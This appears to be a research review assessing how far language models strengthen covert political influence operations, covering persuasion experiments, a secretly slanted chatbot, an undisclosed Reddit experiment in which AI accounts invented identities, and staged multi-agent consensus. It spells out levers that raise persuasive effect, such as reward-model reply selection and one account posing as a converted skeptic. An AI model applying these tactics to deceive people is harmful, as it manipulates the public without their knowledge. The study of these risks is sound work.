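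Neither team measured effects on public trust or the news cycle, a limit Bail noted for his own study in PsyPost's *Study finds no evidence Russian troll campaign impacted polarization*. Eady and colleagues suggest that the agency's largest effect may have come from convincing Americans that it had succeeded. If so, people who exaggerated the threat contributed to that effect.

Linvill and his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren have since measured propaganda's effect on what people discuss. They explained their method to Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in the interview *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. The Russian campaign Storm-1516 had spread 11 invented stories about purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and his family. Most contained a word that people rarely used with his name, such as "Cartier" or "yacht." The researchers measured the share of X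 posts mentioning Zelensky that also contained the word, before and after each story appeared. In the week after its release, a story accounted for about 8 percent of all talk about Zelensky on average.

A keyword count can include posts that mock or debunk a story, but those posts still keep people talking about it. US Vice President JD Vance repeated one of Storm-1516's fabrications, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). A survey of Twitter users' opinions would not measure either effect.

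Even so, the result partly supports the skeptics. Storm-1516 usually released its stories through influencers who already had followers, in communities that wanted to believe the stories. Linvill takes Storm-1516 seriously but dismisses the Chinese data center campaign because only Storm-1516 had an audience. Better writing would not have given the Chinese campaign one.

### The reply

People who expect conversational agents to transform influence operations can accept nearly all of this. They argue that earlier operations failed because they were clumsy and one-way. The Internet Research Agency mostly put posts into feeds, and the effect of those posts is weak evidence of what an agent could do by answering one person's objections. In *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026), the psychologist David Rand discusses experiments in which conversations with AI reduced belief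 in conspiracy theories and shifted voters' candidate preferences.

Some replies to this view don't address the difficulty of finding an audience. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told reporters that operators could now develop and deliver content with an efficiency, speed and scale "that we've never seen before," Axios reported. A skeptic would say that this describes producing content rather than getting people to see it.

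The better reply is that models can also help find an audience. Senator Mark Warner says in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) that the tools can help foreign actors "identify audiences to target." Good writing can also reach the existing readers of legitimate news outlets. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to create seven imaginary reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Linvill said the copy seemed authentic enough that legitimate outlets published it. Chatbots may offer another route to an audience. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake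 video about a Texas Senate candidate.

An account with no followers can also reach an audience by replying to a popular post. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) found at least 686 accounts on X using LLMs to do this during US election campaigns. A single reply to a stranger's post is still closer to a one-way message than to a conversation. Whether it becomes a conversation depends on whether anyone answers and what the bot does next.

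The skeptics are right that posting more won't help an operation that has no audience. They have much less evidence about agents that seek people out and talk to them, because the operations they studied mostly didn't do that.

### Where the two views part

Both sides agree that LLMs make content cheaper and that many exposed operations have had small audiences. They disagree on three points:

1. **Whether laboratory effects survive covert conditions.** Unlike a paid volunteer, the target of a covert operation can ignore the message, leave halfway through, or suspect the stranger's motives. If the effect mostly disappears under those conditions, cheap conversation won't matter much.
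2. **Whether real operations hold conversations and reach people.** The skeptics expect most operators to keep using models for bulk content that few people see, instead of the long exchanges that the transformation view predicts.
3. **Whether coordination stays visible.** A persona account needs time to earn trust. If platforms can still remove networks within days, good conversational skills are of little use. If accounts that word every post differently can go unnoticed for months, they have time to build the audience that earlier operations lacked.

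## How far a conversation with a persuasive model moves people

Researchers have measured AI persuasion under easy conditions, in surveys where people knowingly talk with a model. Participants usually sign up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. These surveys provide a baseline for judging whether AI persuasion also works under covert conditions. A typical conversation moves views on a policy by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. That is a lot for a few minutes of typing, but most of the effect wears off within a month, and researchers disagree about what produces it.

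### The levers experiments

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest of these studies. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100. Most then had a text conversation with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular stance, and rated the statements again. The stances covered 707 issues. Participants earned their fee after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

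A persuasive conversation moved opinion an average of 9.4 points relative to the control group, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. Among participants contacted again a month after talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained, or roughly 3 to 4 points. An operation trying to sway a vote would therefore need to hold its conversations shortly before the vote or keep repeating them.

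The researchers also varied the model, its training and its instructions, to see which of these "levers" mattered most.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 with GPT-4o, 3.6 with GPT-4.5 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, added to open-source models | 2.3 |
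| The same addition to commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

### Size and training

The estimate for computing power comes from a line fitted across 17 models, the largest of which used more than 10,000 times as much as the smallest. Among commercial models alone, size didn't reliably predict persuasiveness. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, yet they differ in persuasiveness by more than the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. The difference presumably comes from post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves.

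Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no detectable difference. For the second kind, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-source model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

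This result matters for covert operations because no AI provider monitors the requests when an operator runs a small model privately. But the reward model was trained on data from people who rated their opinions before and after a conversation. Someone running a swarm of persona accounts sees only replies and likes, so they would have to pay for a large survey or obtain someone else's reward model.

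### Facts as the active ingredient

Each model received one of eight instructions on how to argue. Some told it to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or use deep canvassing, which means drawing out the other person's views before making a case. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction.

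The researchers counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. However, the researchers randomly assigned the prompts, not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model sound more confident, and nobody has separated the two effects.

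Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same information prompt to newer models and found that it didn't help overall. They measured the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side. With the prompt, the effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on that share rose from 17 to 20 percentage points, while the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 20 to 11. GPT-4.1 had also done worse with the prompt in their earlier experiment, so the drop probably isn't due to chance. They tested only two issues, both familiar to Americans, and people may have already heard most of the relevant facts, though that wouldn't explain why the prompt helped Claude.

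Facts also had little effect in one of the experiments that Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026) report in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*. They assigned 554 people in the UK to several kinds of conversation or to a static flyer, and compared the results with those of a neutral chatbot. Correcting misconceptions about refugees in conversation raised support for helping them by 1.1 points, which could easily be chance, while an immersive role-play raised it by 9.7 points. In Kenya, with 250 participants, corrections raised support by 6.9 points and role-play by 12.6. General perceptions of refugees didn't change detectably in either country. Role-play needs a willing partner, so an agent posing as a stranger on Facebook would have a hard time using it.

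Supplying facts is probably a good default for changing opinions about policy, but how well it works depends on the model and the subject.

### The loss of accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent of the claims above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

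The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given the information prompt, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. This version was more persuasive than its August 2024 predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Adding the reward model to open-source models lowered their accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

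In the version of their paper accepted by Science, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model combining every method they studied for increasing persuasion would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate, or roughly seven inaccurate claims. The average model in the study made 5.6 claims per conversation, 16 percent of them inaccurate, or about one.

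However, the inaccurate claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones weren't more persuasive. The researchers also told one model to make facts up, and it became no more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The inaccuracies may occur because a model that makes many claims runs out of true ones.

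It matters little to a propagandist whether false claims make a message more persuasive, as long as they don't make it less so. David Rand, who co-wrote the paper, discussed this on the podcast with Rozenshtein and colleagues. According to the podcast's summary, the factual claims that make AI persuasive need not be true to be effective. But these conversations were private, so nobody else could object. In a public thread, each false claim would give other users a chance to post a correction.

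### Why personalization adds so little

Fear of tailored propaganda became widespread after Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, drew publicity for claims that it had "microtargeted" voters in 2016. The same fear makes GoLaxy's profiles of politicians look sinister, because if a model could find the argument that works on each person, a detailed profile would make propaganda aimed at that person more effective.

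Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalizing a model's persuasion. They put each participant's initial rating and stated reasons in the model's prompt. They also fine-tuned models on conversations that came with those details and nine further facts, such as age, ideology and party. Finally, they gave the same information to the reward model. Personalization added 0.43 points on average to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

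Their explanation is that people respond to arguments in much the same way. Tailoring helps only if different people need different messages:

gain from perfect tailoring = average effect when each person gets their own best message − average effect of the best single message

Suppose there are two arguments for a policy, one about cost and one about fairness. The cost argument moves half the public by 10 points and the other half by 8, and the fairness argument does the reverse. Sending either argument to everyone moves people by 9 points on average. Sending each person the argument that works better on them moves people by 10, a gain of 1 point. If the model picks the better argument for only three people in four, the average is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 = 9.5, and the gain is half a point, close to what the experiments found. If the cost argument works better on everyone, using personal data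 to choose between the two adds nothing.

A second possible explanation is that even a model with no profile of someone can tailor its arguments during a conversation by answering the objections they raise. This can't fully explain the result, because tailoring does little for static messages either. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), messages that GPT-4 wrote using individual users' data were no more persuasive, within the margin of error, than untargeted ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), customized messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

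Some studies do find that personalization helps. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites work showing that messages tailored to personality or values beat generic ones. It also cites an experiment in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two studies. Personalized messages raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other, and messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. In the example above, a model that guesses wrong more than half the time would also do worse than one that doesn't guess.

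Overall, the evidence suggests that giving a model a profile of its listener makes it slightly more persuasive, but that this benefit is easily lost. This evidence covers only how a profile helps a model choose its arguments. An operator could also use a profile to decide whom to approach, which persona to send and which subject is likely to get a reply. The experiments couldn't test these uses because the researchers supplied both the listener and the subject.

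### Voters and candidates

A choice between two famous politicians should be harder to influence than an opinion on, say, housing policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could shift such a choice. Before the 2024 US presidential election, they randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to talk with a chatbot that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point preference scale. In *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) report that this was roughly four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020, and they describe the chatbots' effects as durable.

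The experiments covered elections in three countries, and in each country the chatbots moved people toward the candidate they liked less, Science News reports in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Arguments based on facts and evidence, such as those about policy, persuaded people more than arguments about a candidate's character, according to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025). In all three countries, the models that backed right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

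A shift of 3.9 points is less than half the average effect in the levers experiments, as expected for a choice people have thought about for months. It also may not change a vote, since someone who moves from 10 to 14 still strongly prefers Trump. But in a close election, a shift that size could change the votes of some people near the middle. Field experiments on ordinary campaigning find average effects on candidate choice near zero, so campaigns would want this effect even if only a quarter of it held up outside a survey.

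### Chatbots and campaign videos

Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison with political ads is weak because the ad figures come from earlier experiments with different participants and settings. They therefore ran a direct comparison in August 2025 with 12,988 people recruited through Prolific. On in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing in favor, some talked with one of four chatbots, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The video raised the share of people in favor by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

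The researchers had planned the same comparison for a video against a $15 minimum wage, but a technical fault meant participants saw a blank page. They instead estimated the video's effect from their earlier experiment, adjusting for differences between the samples. The estimate was 5.9 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. In a second experiment, with 6,157 people in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 percentage points. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 followed at about 15, and xAI's Grok 4 had the smallest effect, at 11.8. The chatbots argued their assigned side in all but one conversation, so developers' safeguards apparently don't block ordinary political persuasion.

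These figures look bigger than those from the levers experiments partly because they count people who crossed into agreement, and a small change in opinion can be enough to move someone across. Chen and colleagues measured opinions only immediately afterward, so nobody knows how long the advantage over the video lasts. The chatbots also had more time to make their case, typically writing about 600 words over seven turns, while the video was over within a minute. The comparison therefore shows that several minutes with a chatbot are more persuasive than a one-minute ad.

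Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that human persuaders with equal access to the listener do no better than a persuasive model, even when they are world-champion debaters.

### From opinions to actions

Influence operations are often meant to get people to act, for example by signing a petition, donating, protesting or staying home. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actions as well as opinions in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Participants in the treatment group talked with a model for an average of seven minutes about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition and pig welfare. The control group talked with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling. To sign a petition, participants had to go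 to a separate website and enter their real name and email address.

The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Other effects were smaller. In the first experiment, people gave an extra 8 pence of their bonus to the organization behind the petition. They could also raise money for it by clicking a button up to 100 times, and the persuasive conversations added about two clicks. That effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a single petition, on child poverty. The models got people to do things that took little time or money, but there is much less evidence that they could get anyone to do something tedious.

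Surprisingly, changing opinions and prompting action seemed to be separate skills. The models and strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Correlations from so few points are very imprecise, however. A standard calculation gives 95 percent intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79, so a fairly strong link remains possible.

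The results for individual strategies are better evidence. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, which supports the levers findings with newer models. But it was the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

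The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. This complicates the skeptics' argument about Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose posts mainly reached strong Republicans. Messages to people who already agree do little to change public opinion, but they may be a good way to get those people to act. Signatures also remain after a month, when the change in opinion has faded.

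### Conversation and static text

The levers experiments also tested static text, which most influence operations still rely on. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of talking with a model. The message moved opinion by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did, compared with about 9.0 and 10.5 points for conversations with the same models. A message that takes a minute to read therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a much longer conversation.

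Other studies found even less difference. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but their study was smaller than the levers experiments and could easily have missed a 3-point advantage. In the UK refugee experiment, role-play raised support by 7.5 points more than the static flyer did, but the other conversations weren't clearly better than the flyer. Bashardoust and colleagues tested for lasting effects in a further experiment with 554 people. After two weeks, the effect was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

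The total effect on the public also depends on how many people an operator can get to read or talk:

total effect = number of people × average effect per person

On GPT-4o's figures, one conversation persuades as much as about 1.5 attentive readings of a message (9.0 ÷ 6.1). A post therefore has the larger total effect if it gets two attentive readers for every stranger willing to have a nine-minute political discussion. Attentive readers are scarce too, because most people scroll past a post in a second or two. Even so, conversation is only moderately more persuasive than text on these figures. To transform what an operation could achieve, it would have to be far more persuasive, or getting people into a conversation would have to be nearly as easy as getting them to read a post. Conversation makes most sense for an operator who cares more about persuading particular people, such as the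 members of a town council, than about the size of the audience.

### What the experiments have in common

Nearly all these effects were measured in paid participants. Those in the levers experiments could have stopped after two turns but continued, which suggests they found the conversations interesting. But they had already set aside the time, and nothing else on the screen competed for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues call people's willingness to sustain such conversations outside a survey a "critical bottleneck" for AI persuasion.

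The researchers also chose the topics, and for the first levers experiment they picked issues with moderate public support so that opinions could move in either direction. Someone using a persona account to discuss rail policy must first find a person who cares about it, and that person probably has firmer views than a randomly assigned participant. The participants also heard only one side, whereas people in an actual campaign hear opposing arguments from friends, newspapers and rival chatbots, often for weeks.

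Finally, the participants knew that they were talking to a machine. Nature Asia notes that in Lin and colleagues' experiments they also knew it would try to persuade them. In the petition experiments, the models had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. Concealment could make persuasion stronger, because people are less wary, or weaker, because an anonymous stranger has less credibility than a well-known chatbot. The title of one long field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), suggests that hiding the intent does not guarantee success.

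## What remains of the effect when the persuasion is covert

Covert persuasion can hide that the speaker is a machine, or it can hide the speaker's aim. A persona account passes as a person but can argue its case openly. Users of a slanted chatbot know that it's a machine but don't know its aim. Experiments suggest that hiding the machine makes persuasion somewhat less effective, mainly because the model has to write like a person, and that hiding the aim weakens it far more.

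### Writing at a human pace

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or a model, so the study is closer to covert conditions than the levers experiments were. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and most of the conversations were about one of ten UK policies. Human persuaders competed with AI models to persuade people from the same pool, and a control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

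| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Afterward, 43 of the 56 came back for eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by 1 point, which could be chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

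The researchers then limited the AI's replies to about the same length and pace as the debaters'. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. The limited AI tied with the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95 percent interval −1.7 to 1.6). It made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and participants rated it as more human-like.

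A persona account in a chat needs a similar limit, because no human can type 294 words in a second. The limit reduced the AI's effect of about 14 points by 4.2 points, or roughly 30 percent. The AI still tied with the coached champion debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points, about twice as much as the laypeople did. The staff of an influence operation are probably between the laypeople and the tournament winners in skill, and some of them are writing in a second language. An operator could therefore still gain a lot by replacing them with a slowed-down model.

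The AI also raised more money than canvassers did. Compared with the control group, it increased donations to Save the Children from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, while the canvassers increased them by 7 pence. That AI wrote without the limits on length and speed, so the result may not carry over to a persona account.

### Being taken for a person

Even at a human pace, a model might lose persuasive power when people think it's human, because they may see a machine as impartial or find it less embarrassing to admit a mistake to one. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people. Each named a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, and OpenAI's GPT-4o argued against it. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert."

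Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and the label made no detectable difference. Among participants told they were talking to an expert, 45 percent later clearly described their partner as a person, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) go further in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluding that chatbots reduce such beliefs despite being perceived as AI. If so, a persona account becomes only slightly more persuasive by hiding that it is an AI.

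However, the label "expert" gives a speaker credibility that a stranger on Facebook doesn't automatically have, and neither study tested an unknown speaker without credentials. Facts are also unusually useful for refuting conspiracy theories.

Accounts seem more likely to get a reply if they look human. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users small awards from either an ordinary-looking account or an obvious bot, with a one-line message such as a compliment on their reasoning. The study covered 2,442 cases, including a control group that got no award. Recipients were more likely to reply to the account that looked human, but the awards didn't make them more active on Reddit, so a friendly message may start a conversation without changing anything else.

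Persuaders who hide their aim avoid suspicion that can weaken their effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans who talked with a model about politics. Some first read a short warning that models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may present information selectively. In the control groups, opinions moved about 8 points toward the model's side. The warning cut this shift by 48 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 37 to 60 percent. Also telling people which side the model would take didn't detectably reduce the shift further.

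The warning had no detectable effect on people's general trust in AI. But a related study, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found a small drop in trust after people were warned that a model was biased, so a warning that protects people from persuasion may also lower their trust.

Warnings like these suit chatbots that people know are chatbots. A platform can't attach one to a persona account it hasn't found, and someone who believes they are arguing with a retired fisherman has no reason to think a warning about chatbots applies. But the result also shows how much less persuasive a persona could become if its target grew suspicious.

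In the expert study, listeners were barely more likely to feel lied to when a larger share of the persuader's claims were false (correlation 0.05).

### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

The best test of covert persuasion is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

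Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one overt conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, covert persuasion shifted answers by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the overt conversation shifted them by about 21.

One reason is that the slanted chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. The researchers had picked the topic because it connects to everyday subjects such as jobs and money, yet the chatbot raised it in only 3.4 percent of the treated group's conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of that group still hadn't encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40 percent of the treated group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

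Low exposure doesn't explain the whole gap. Assignment to the slanted chatbot raised the share of people who heard it argue its side by 51 percentage points, so the effect of actually hearing the argument was:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. A likely reason is that the chatbot typically spent just 54 words on basic income when it came up in the covert chats, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Repetition didn't make up for the shorter arguments. People whose earlier conversations suggested many openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those with few, but they were no more persuaded.

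Users of the slanted chatbot were slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. Raising the subject more often would probably have persuaded more people, but it would also have annoyed more of them.

This is good evidence against the fear that an AI company could quietly tilt an election through its assistant, at least by changing the assistant's instructions. It is weaker evidence about persona accounts. The chatbot had to wait for its user to mention something relevant, whereas a persona account can search for people who are already arguing about a wind farm and join in. It also doesn't have to hide its opinion. The retired fisherman can say outright that turbines will ruin the town, because he only has to hide that he is a fake persona. Once somebody is arguing with him, the conversation is more like the overt chat than like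 eight weeks of passing remarks.

In other ways, the chatbot's task was easier than a fake account's would be. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week with the chatbot, and it did useful work for the participants, whereas social media users have no obligation to reply to a fake account.

### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The experiment is the closest thing to a field test of persona accounts, and its subjects never agreed to take part. Posters on the forum can award a "delta" to a comment that makes them reconsider.

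*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post itself. Personalized replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their posting history. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after about 15 minutes. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

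| Type of comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalized AI reply | 18% |
| Generic AI reply | 17% |
| AI reply in the community's style | 9% |
| Human comment | 3% |

The comparison with humans is the study's main result but also its weakest, because the researchers randomized only which kind of AI reply a post received, not whether a person or an AI replied. The human figure also covers everyone who commented directly on a post, including people who wrote one quick sentence, while each AI reply was the best of 16 candidates. The comparison between generic and personalized replies is more reliable because it was randomized, and it fits the survey evidence that personalization adds little.

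The researchers also dropped all posts that were later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. If people who weren't persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, this would inflate the success rate. The Decoder reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments across the whole experiment, or 7.7 percent. That is less than half the rate claimed for the generic and personalized replies, though still nearly three times the human rate. The totals may not count comments in the same way, so the true advantage is uncertain.

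The experiment also took place on r/ChangeMyView, where people ask strangers to change their minds and a delta can mean only that someone found an argument worth considering. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzes the comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release and reports that some users questioned whether all the posters were human. The 1,532 released comments are spread across 1,515 threads, so the accounts almost always posted only once in a thread. The experiment therefore tested well-written replies and provides almost no evidence about long conversations.

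It does suggest that a persona account can avoid some of the limits on length and speed. The typical comment was 226 words long, which is normal on a forum, and users there don't expect a reply within two minutes.

The accounts also invented identities, a tactic that isn't open to an honest chatbot. The forum's moderators list some of them in a post titled *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the comments and found that 43 percent claimed some identity and 65 percent appealed to personal experience. They didn't test whether those comments earned more deltas. Such a test would be useful because invented experience is probably the main thing a persona account adds to a chatbot's arguments.

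The researchers write that users never voiced a suspicion that an AI had written the comments. But Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 accounts that Jaidka and Ahmed count, so the moderators could list only 13 that were still active.

According to the moderators, the researchers switched from arguments based on values to personalized ones without consulting the university's ethics commission. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university formally warned the lead researcher but stood by its approval of the study. Jaidka and Ahmed say the preprint has since been removed, which makes it hard to settle the questions about deleted posts and the human baseline.

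### Several agents on one side

The accounts on Reddit each worked alone, whereas the forecast about AI swarms depends on many personas appearing to agree. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. Everyone got the same arguments, so only the number of speakers differed. The groups of agents changed people's opinions more than the single agent did.

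This result is striking because the participants knew that all the agents were AI, so they had no good reason to treat five copies of a model as five independent sources. But with only about 31 people in each condition, the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

Agreement among agents seems to be more persuasive on questions of fact than on questions of value. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people into group chats with three agents. On factual questions, participants changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them from the start, but the arrangement of the agents made less difference on questions of value. Some participants who found the agents repetitive or scripted inferred that they were coordinating, and became surer of their original view. A swarm whose personas sound alike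 could therefore strengthen some of the opinions it is trying to change.

Adding voices may not be enough to make a message more persuasive. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), a second agent increased attitude change only when it visibly came around to the persuader's side. An operator could easily stage this with two accounts, one posing as a skeptic who gives in after a few replies.

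Two other studies are further from politics. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) had groups of people and agents settle on descriptions of abstract shapes over 40 rounds. People were reluctant to adopt the words of partners they took for AI, but less so as agents made up more of the group. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found no reliable advantage in spreading the same messages across several sources. But its audience was also made up of LLM agents, which may not respond to a crowd as people do.

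Synthetic consensus therefore probably adds some persuasive effect, at least on questions of fact. None of these studies tested the forecast scenario, in which people meet the personas in separate communities over several months and take them for unconnected members. The effect could be larger there, because people would have a reason to count each persona's opinion separately. It could also be smaller, because most people skim a thread, while a participant in a group chat reads every message.

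### From reach to changed minds

All these effects apply to people who are already paying attention. To estimate what an operation achieves, the effect has to be multiplied by the share of people who get that far:

minds changed = people reached × share who reply × share of those who stay × net shift among those who stay

Suppose that persona accounts reach a million people, 1 percent reply, 30 percent of those stay for a real conversation, and a net 10 in 100 of those change sides:

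1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 300

The first three figures are assumptions, but the last has some support. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, chatbots disclosed as AI raised the share of people on their side by about 12 to 20 percentage points. If a persona loses 30 percent of that effect by writing at human length, 8 to 14 points remain. This assumes that strangers who answer a fake account are as persuadable as paid participants, which probably overstates the effect.

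The table changes one figure at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Step | Starting figure | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 (assumed) | 100,000 → 30 minds changed | 10,000,000 → 3,000 |
| Share who reply | 1% (assumed) | 0.1% → 30 | 5% → 1,500 |
| Share of those who stay | 30% (assumed) | 10% → 100 | 60% → 600 |
| Net shift | 10 in 100 (rough estimate from experiments) | 5 in 100 → 150 | 20 in 100 → 600 |

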